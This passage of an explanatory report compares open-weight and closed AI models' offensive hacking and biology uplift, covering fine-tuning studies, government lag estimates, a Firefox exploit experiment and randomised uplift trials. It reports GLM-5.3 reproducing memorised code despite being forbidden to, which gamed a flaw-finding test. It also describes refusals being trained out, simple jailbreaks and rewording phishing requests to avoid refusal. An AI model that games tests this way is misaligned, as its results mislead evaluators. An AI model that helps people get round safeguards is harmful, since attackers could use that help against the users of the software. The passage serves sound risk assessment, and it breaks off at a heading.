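
Researchers can test Uren's claim that the OALABS hacker could now do the same work with a downloaded model. They give open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks and compare the results. These tests avoid the bias in the record of known attacks, because the researchers know which model they are running. But they only measure what a model can do when skilled people use it. The harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack, and what else they could have used.

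### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0%. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

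The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested it on professional-level challenges that were not in the training set and on five simulated networks. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. On the simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless they had hints.

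The model usually failed because it mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools, or gave up too early on an approach that was working, all problems that have little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries may be practical for someone searching code on their own computer, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off an alarm long before then.

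Training helped more in biology. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. It generally did better than three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, though often only slightly. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss without the extra training. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small risk, and OpenAI released it.

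This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for in 2024, since it compares a model with both closed and open alternatives before its release. But for the biology comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, which assumes that attackers could get the same help from the public version with enough trickery. If o3's safeguards stop many attackers, their real alternative is something weaker than o3, and gpt-oss adds more risk than the comparison suggests. This makes little difference in hacking, because the public version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

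However, the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already download and overestimated what the new model would add. They acknowledge that their measurements are noisy. OpenAI had a stake in the result because it wanted to release the model, but its researchers published enough detail for outsiders to see where the comparison is weak.

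The result is now more than a year old, and much stronger models are free to download. An attacker therefore has little reason to choose gpt-oss, and whatever risk it added in 2025 has probably shrunk. The study is also no reason to be reassured about the stronger models. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases, none of them a big step beyond the last, could still reach dangerous levels of capability, and that developers should therefore look at absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

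### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers often summarise these comparisons as a capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given test. If an open-weight model released in June matches a closed one released in February, the lag is four months. During that time, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download an equally capable model.

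In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight normally require someone with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which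 was five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

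AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no security team or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. That would help someone who wants to try thousands of poorly defended targets, but it's not much use if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. AISI used other companies' servers for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

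The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, reached a very similar estimate for GLM-5.2. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that the model's hacking ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Its overall ability is closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

One of CAISI's tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, together with the patch for each flaw. The model earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running an attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and made it available only to selected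 defenders.

CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure capability, but the public can't get those versions. For a task that the public version of Opus 4.8 blocks, GLM-5.2 should be compared with the help an attacker can still get from Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 could be the best model available to an attacker for such a task, even though it's months behind.

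GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. CAISI regards these figures as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, since anyone who runs it themselves can remove the refusals.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger open-weight models followed within about ten weeks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable publicly released closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

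On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32%, but it never ran an attacker's own code on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. So in July the best open-weight model apparently still couldn't do one important thing that closed models often could.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by having it practise. By Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported for a news agency, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% in CAISI's July assessment. Testers set up the benchmark differently, but that is unlikely to explain a jump of this size.

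Anthropic then ran its own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

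Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the finding supports Anthropic's argument that dangerous models need safeguards. But it is also awkward for the company, because a free model had nearly caught up with one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. CAISI had also tested GLM-5.3 earlier that month and, as Fasano and colleagues note, judged it the best open-weight model at hacking.

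The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based partly on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, found other routes through the network when one was closed, and repaired its own tools.

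Irregular also found evidence that some high scores may overstate how well a model can find new flaws in unfamiliar programs. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal the planted flaw. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this probably distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

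### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Anthropic's result implies a lag of between four and five months, since Mythos Preview was released in April and the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months before August, when Mythos Preview had not yet been released.

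Both may be right. Epoch AI's estimate comes from an index that it says originally combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Anthropic's figure of 50 exploits is for one skill, and Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 for something very close to it. The model may be unusually good at writing exploits but more ordinary at the rest of an attack, which would also fit its three successes out of 13 in Irregular's scenarios. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and estimated in the spring that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder.

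| Tester | Open-weight model | Type of test | Closed models it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | several benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | writing exploits | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
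| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | index of benchmarks | best models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag in months can hide how much the difference between open-weight and closed models matters, because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview, released about two months later, produced 181 working exploits. Open-weight models were four or five months behind in both June and September 2026. In June, the best one attackers could download was at the level of Opus 4.6 and almost never wrote a working exploit on its own. By September, they could download one that nearly matched Mythos Preview at this task.

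The lag also depends on how much computing the testers allow. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) increased the length of the tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. A determined attacker might use more tokens than the testers did, so a score at a fixed budget may understate what the model can do.

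Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up, so these tests don't show how long the best closed models will keep the lead they had over Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. AISI cautioned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 matched those jumps, at least in writing exploits, within weeks of that warning.

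### Six versions of Firefox

Benchmarks mostly use old flaws or simulated networks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on current versions of a browser with about 200 million users.

When Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixes a security flaw, it publishes the corrected code before the next version of the browser reaches users. The time in between is called the patch gap. An attacker who reads the correction during this time can work out what the flaw was and attack people whose browsers still have it. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the best closed models, so few attackers could do it.

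The Epoch AI team tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could now leave the work to GLM-5.3. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information public on the day of release. The model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on or downloading anything.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

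The model needed more than the published fix to complete an attack. In one case, it used a fix for a memory error to gain control of part of the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. After crashes and failed attempts, it added the remaining stages. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that was not yet public. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version of 27 October, so attacks of this kind should now be harder.

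The figure of $1,000 leaves out most of what the experiment cost. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic copy of the environment in which the model could practise offline. The six successful attacks account for only about $6,000 of this. An attacker starting from nothing would have to do some of the same preparation, but probably less, since researchers also pay to measure things an attacker doesn't care about. Once somebody has a working set-up, they can reuse it every time a new version comes out, or sell it.

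The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on that too. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, which early benchmark results suggested might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Moonshot planned to release its weights in early November.

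The failure may be compatible with a seemingly contrary claim in an article that AI agents wrote for Le Fil IA, a French news site, in September 2026. According to the article, Anthropic found that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 had built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. It is much easier to attack an old version of a browser through a flaw that someone has already pointed out than to get past all the current version's protections. The $20.40 is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to attack people who keep Chrome up to date.

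In the Firefox experiment, the researchers triggered no refusals or other safeguards from any company that hosted GLM-5.3, including Z.ai. But they did not report giving the same job to the public version of a closed model with its safeguards on, which limits what the experiment shows about marginal risk. If the closed model had also done the work, the attack would show how dangerous AI has become, but not that open weights increased the danger. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques failed on Claude, which makes it less likely that a closed model would have done the work but doesn't rule it out.

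Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall. They recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week, but a week is still several times longer than the 12 hours GLM-5.3 took at its fastest.

### From attacks with Claude to attacks with open weights

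These tests allow a much stronger version of the 2024 objection. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points to the extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic documented, in which the attackers left much of the work to Claude. Saxe argues that criminals could use a model like GLM-5.2 to run the same kind of operation privately, managing teams of AI agents and checking on them only occasionally. On this argument, an open-weight model now matches the closed model already used in real attacks, so attackers can do the same with nobody watching.

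The hacker in the OALABS case relied almost entirely on Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 through AISI's simulated network and did better on the short tasks, so Uren was probably right that the hacker could have done most of the same work with an open-weight model. The models released since then are better still. But inferring equal harm from equal test scores requires several more assumptions.

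Test results are a guide to real attacks only if the open-weight model performs as well in the field as it does in tests. The best evidence that it doesn't is the attacker in Zhuhai, whose DeepSeek agent chose its own targets and failed to break into any of them. But that attempt was in May 2026, before GLM-5.2 came out.

Long attacks also magnify small differences in how often models succeed at each step. If an attack has 32 equally hard, independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 98.5% of the time will finish the attack about 62% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 93% of the time will finish about 10% of the time. These rates are close to the results on The Last Ones, where the best closed models finished six or seven attempts out of ten and Kimi K3 finished one.

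The difference between 10% and 62% matters a lot to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. It matters less to a thief who will rob anyone, because open-weight models are cheap enough for him to try more targets. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Some attackers also have to want to switch to open-weight models. The OALABS hacker met so few refusals from closed models that he had little reason to look for an alternative. Hacking with an agent still takes skill, and Axios reported in June that attackers did not yet have the skills to use AI on as large a scale as they wanted. Attackers who want privacy also need their own hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on powerful data-centre chips, which few criminals own. Criminals can rent such chips or use a company that hosts the model,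 but the provider could then in principle see what they are doing. In the Firefox experiment, none of the hosts seems to have objected.

The targets must also still be vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives, and the lag gives defenders time to fix flaws before then. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Attackers could not use GLM-5.3 to exploit the flaws fixed before late August against people who had installed the fixes. But many people install fixes late, and the Firefox experiment shows that attackers can learn from a published fix where to look. A few months' notice also does little for organisations with weak passwords, like the victims of the FortiGate attacker.

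These assumptions are all plausible for many ordinary intrusions. Attackers can probably now do with open-weight models much of what they did with Claude in 2025. This is a change from 2023, when the one open-weight model Hazell tried wrote a worse phishing email than GPT-4 did.

But the argument starts from attacks that the safeguards on closed models failed to prevent, which weakens it as an argument about marginal risk. If Claude would have helped the attacker anyway, a free model that can do the same adds little harm, except by lowering the attacker's costs and letting attacks continue that Anthropic would have cut short.

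The case that open-weight models add harm is stronger for capabilities that closed providers have managed to withhold. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and found no malicious hacking with it. Less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which wrote exploits nearly as well. An attacker who uses GLM-5.3 to write an exploit that the public versions of closed models would have refused to write has gained something from open weights that was otherwise hard to get.

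How much attackers have gained from GLM-5.3 depends on how well the safeguards on public closed models hold up against people who try harder than Anthropic's testers did. Simple techniques failed on Claude, but a patient attacker would go on to try others. If such attackers can often get past the safeguards, GLM-5.3 saved them some trouble, but if they rarely can, it gave them an ability they could hardly have got otherwise.

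## Trials that compare people with and without a model

To measure how much a model helps people, researchers recruit a group, give the model to some of them at random, and compare the results. The improvement over the control group is called uplift. Attack reports can't measure uplift, because nobody can observe the same attacker trying again without AI. Benchmarks can't either, because they usually test a model on its own. For example, GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox when researchers at Epoch AI ran it, but that doesn't show how well an ordinary criminal would do with the model, or how much worse the same criminal would do without it.

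A trial measures what a model adds to the tools its control group may use. If the control group has the internet but no AI, the trial measures what AI adds to existing tools, not what open weights add.

### Phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email, chosen at random, and recorded who clicked the link. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails written by human experts and emails written by AI each got 54%, and AI-written emails that a person had checked got 56%.

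With about 25 people in each group, one extra click changes a group's click rate by about four percentage points, so the trial is too small to rank the three more effective kinds of message. The gap between them and the ordinary scam email is unlikely to be due to chance. But the scam email was barely personalised, so personalisation may explain much of the gap, whether a person or an AI writes the message. Compared with the experts, AI mainly saved labour. Researching a target and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost about four cents.

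*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reported an earlier experiment with 112 people. GPT-4's messages reached click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for messages that people wrote using psychological techniques. The newer models' messages were apparently as effective as those written by people, although the two experiments used different people and messages.

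The 2024 trial used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same thing if asked for an "email". This supports the co-author's 2024 argument that refusals do little against phishing. The researchers also tried Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, but sent none of its messages, so the trial can't show whether they would have worked as well as the closed models' messages.

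Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, used open-weight models in a test on 7,741 employees of a German university. To simulate an attacker who wants to keep an operation secret from AI companies, they ran small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft on their own hardware. The models searched for public information about each target and wrote a personalised email for about three cents. The click rate was 10.0% for these emails, about 4% for generic emails, and 24.2% for emails that a researcher spent seven minutes each personalising by hand.

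The paper reports an almost threefold gain over generic emails, partly because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who clicked less often. Among employees who did have such information, generic emails were clicked roughly 5% of the time when a person wrote them and 7% when GPT-4o, a closed model, did. In this group, personalisation by open-weight models multiplied the click rate by between 1.5 and 2.

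The experiment also tested whether such emails get past a spam filter, which Hazell had not done. The university deliberately let the test emails through its spam filter, but when the researchers tested the filter on 3,949 of them, it flagged one.

No group received personalised emails from a closed model. In a small side test, ChatGPT wrote better profiles of the targets than the local models did, so an attacker who didn't mind being monitored might have done better with ChatGPT. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to write the training examples for their local email writer.

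### Hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND asked 157 people to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safeguards on, and half had no AI.

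Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical experience. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder attacks, so those tasks could hardly have revealed a difference. Half of the AI users encountered refusals, and 40% of those users had to ask at least three more times. A model without refusals would have spared them the repeated requests, but the trial doesn't show how many more attacks they would have finished.

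These results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using publicly available models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. This was not a new trial, so the comparison is with the earlier control group, who had almost never solved the harder challenges without AI. An agent that solves them easily is therefore a very large help.

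In *Beyond Automation*, a trial published in November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues matched 40 people into pairs with similar experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to work without AI and let the other use the agent Claude Code, connected to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this model partly because it seldom interrupted such work on safety grounds.

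After eight hours, people with the agent had found 15.3 weaknesses on average, compared with 5.6 for people without AI. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got into the internal network, as did three of the 20 without AI. The agent on its own found 22 weaknesses but never got into the internal network, which a benchmark of the model alone would have recorded as a failure. People with the agent also strayed onto forbidden machines far more often, which is a serious fault in an honest tester but would not matter to a criminal.

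Closed models with safeguards helped little in the RAND trial, while a permissive model from a company known for open weights helped a lot in this one. Openness may not be the reason, because the trials differed in other ways. RAND's participants used chatbots from 2025, while those in the later trial used an agent that could run commands itself. The tasks and the people also differed. Claude Code, running on closed models, succeeded on RAND's own challenges, which suggests that better models and agents account for much of the difference.

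### Biology

Kapoor and colleagues cited early trials by RAND and OpenAI, which found that access to a model gave no significant advantage over the internet alone. RAND tested only 15 teams, used models from summer 2023, and asked for written plans. Later trials involved more people, newer models, and, in one case, real laboratory work.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either the internet or an unreleased Amazon model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. The researchers had set a threshold beforehand for how large an improvement would count as material, and only the radiological plans reached it. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filter,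 and in a retest the improvement fell below the threshold. This suggests that safeguards can reduce uplift, at least while the weights stay private.

Novices gained much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Answers were about four times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

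Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants had to teach themselves the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, practising on a virus that researchers use routinely. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the best closed models, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

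AI may still have affected how many people finished. People with AI finished 0.79 times as often as people without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Loosely speaking, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers planned the trial assuming that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, a factor of 2.1. That factor lies inside the interval, so the trial can't rule out an effect as large as the one it was designed to find. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate.

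Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them learned to keep human cells alive (69% against 55%). The trial makes a fivefold increase in completed work unlikely.

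The trial is also indirect evidence about open-weight models. With the classifiers off, participants faced fewer restrictions than the public does with closed models. If that access gave novices little help with laboratory work, the weaker open-weight models of the time probably gave them little too. This reasoning doesn't extend to the much stronger models of 2026.

### What the participants don't have to do

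Most participants in these trials were students, paid volunteers or university staff. A criminal may be more determined, work for months and pick the easiest target, so trials can understate what real attackers gain. Trials can also overstate it, because a participant needn't worry that an AI company will report the conversation to the police.

Ethical concerns limit how realistic a trial can be. The German university insisted on warning its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced the number of clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious AI-written messages looked, because sending the messages to real targets would have raised substantial ethical concerns. This method doesn't measure whether real targets would read the messages, however innocent they look.

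Researchers also end these trials well before any harm occurs. A trial that counts clicks doesn't measure how many lead to theft, and nobody tried to carry out the plans in Amazon's trial. The laboratory trial gave participants equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. If AI is good at helping with the stages that a trial leaves out, the trial will underestimate its uplift. If most attackers fail at those stages, a large uplift on the tested stages may lead to very little extra harm.

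### A trial with three groups

A trial aimed at the 2024 dispute would compare people who have:

1. existing tools, such as web search and ordinary hacking software, but no AI;
2. the same tools and a closed model with its safeguards on;
3. the same tools and an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

Suppose 10% of the people with existing tools complete an attack, compared with 25% of those with the closed model and 32% of those with the open-weight model. The closed model, which has safeguards, then adds 15 percentage points. The open-weight model adds 22 points compared with no AI, but only 7 compared with the closed model. Openness therefore contributes 7 points for people who could have used the closed model anyway.

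None of the trials described here has all three groups:

| Trial | What the control group had | What the AI group had |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, phishing | ordinary and expert-written emails | closed models, with refusals easily avoided |
| Czybik and colleagues, phishing | generic and hand-personalised emails | small open-weight models |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | no AI | closed models with safeguards |
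| Yu and colleagues, hacking | no AI | an agent with a permissive DeepSeek model |
| Gupta and colleagues, attack plans | internet | an unreleased Amazon model |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology on a computer | internet | several leading models with safeguards |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | internet | closed models without safety classifiers |

One obstacle is the number of participants needed. In the invented example, researchers would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point difference between no AI and the closed model. They would need about 650 per group to have the same chance of detecting the 7-point difference between the two models. Of the trials in the table, only the German phishing experiment had enough people to detect a difference that small.

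The 7 points would also reflect both the lack of safeguards and any difference in ability between the models. If the open-weight model were much weaker, people using it might do worse than people using the closed one, and openness would seem to reduce the danger. But attackers can still use the closed model after a weaker one is released. Adding a group with access to both models would solve this, because its members could also use whichever worked better.

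The size of the difference would depend on how well the closed model's safeguards work. *Second Key Update* (2025), an update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time, and that there were important gaps in the evidence on how safeguards perform in the real world. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that some closed models have since become harder to trick, so a trial with 2025 models might underestimate what openness adds now.

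Besides refusing requests, closed providers monitor users and ban those they catch misusing the model. If a provider exempts trial participants from bans, the trial will overstate how useful the closed model is to attackers and understate how much openness contributes. To avoid this, the provider's monitoring team would have to treat participants like any other users, and anyone it caught would have to continue the trial without the model.

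## What happened after capable open-weight models were released

Z.ai's releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 can each serve as a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but whose effects they can study. If open weights add a lot of harm, attacks should have become more frequent or more damaging once anyone could download a model that writes exploits. By October 2026, people were citing the months after the two releases in the debate over open-weight models.

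### The releases

Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026. Nine days later, Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) that it had crossed a threshold he had been watching for. The model has an MIT licence, as Lambert notes in his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), so anyone may use, change, sell or share copies.

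Axios reported that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments during the two weeks between announcing the model and publishing its weights. Within days of the weights' release, several developers had posted versions with the refusals removed, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the debate. Anthropic's researchers made such a version on their first attempt, for about $4,400 in computing. The model's refusal rate on one standard test fell from over 90% to about 3%.

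Anyone who starts counting attacks from the announcement therefore includes two weeks in which criminals could not yet download the model.

### What people forecast

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects forecasts from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic had written that such cyber abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected the model to give attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software and wrote that "it would be chaos".

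In June, Saxe made a forecast about GLM-5.2, a model that people could download. Saxe argued that until then, attackers who used the best models had to accept that an AI company was logging everything they typed. Even those who kept opening new accounts and talked the model into helping risked exposing their methods and targets later. Saxe said they could train GLM-5.2 to stop refusing requests and run it on eight data-centre chips in a warehouse. Saxe expected an underground market in access to such models, like the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords, and thought large-scale automation of attacks would probably begin before the end of the year.

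This argument depends on how much the logging had held attackers back. It probably deterred some. The operator of Xanthorox seems to have avoided features that might attract Google's attention. But the OALABS hacker and the FortiGate attacker used Claude anyway, and forum users had been adopting it in large numbers since January. A commenter on Saxe's essay was surprised that attackers hadn't already adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, and suggested that big models are hard to run and the companies hosting them may be watching.

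Saxe thought it was too late to keep such agents from attackers, and did not propose stopping open releases. Saxe instead proposed getting the best closed models to defenders quickly, even if some attackers also gained access to the models.

### Lambert's verdict after a month

Lambert had been sceptical from the start. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he pointed out that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had passed. He guessed that running a model as large as Mythos would take around 100 high-end chips and cost about $10,000 a day, so many more people could download it than run it. He was also reassured that open-weight models usually took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed laboratories could do. But he admitted that hacking might be a capability that made releasing weights "morally grey", and that he didn't know how much damage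 attacks on the world's software could do.

The delay turned out to be under five months, at least for writing exploits. By 6 October Lambert was arguing instead that nothing much had happened. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that people feared and its weights had been public for over a month, but there was little public evidence of a change. He also wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Incidents would clearly have increased, in his view, but this would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He thought critics of open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction and were set up to be wrong. According to Blanco, Lambert also noted that most publicly documented attacks involved closed models, and cautioned that it would take years to learn the true answer.

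The forecasts Lambert quotes are harder to falsify than that, because none of them gives a date or a measure of harm, and Anthropic wrote only that the fallout "could" be severe. They were also about Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent months using Mythos to find flaws, so a quiet September can only show what happens when such a model is released after a long warning, not what attackers would have done in April, when those flaws were still open. Even if Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, his claim about an accidental release of Mythos therefore doesn't follow.

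His own forecast is also hard to falsify. An "acceleration" could mean 10% more attacks or three times as many. Investigators trace so few attacks to a particular model that a month without a known case is weak evidence that there were none.

### Black October

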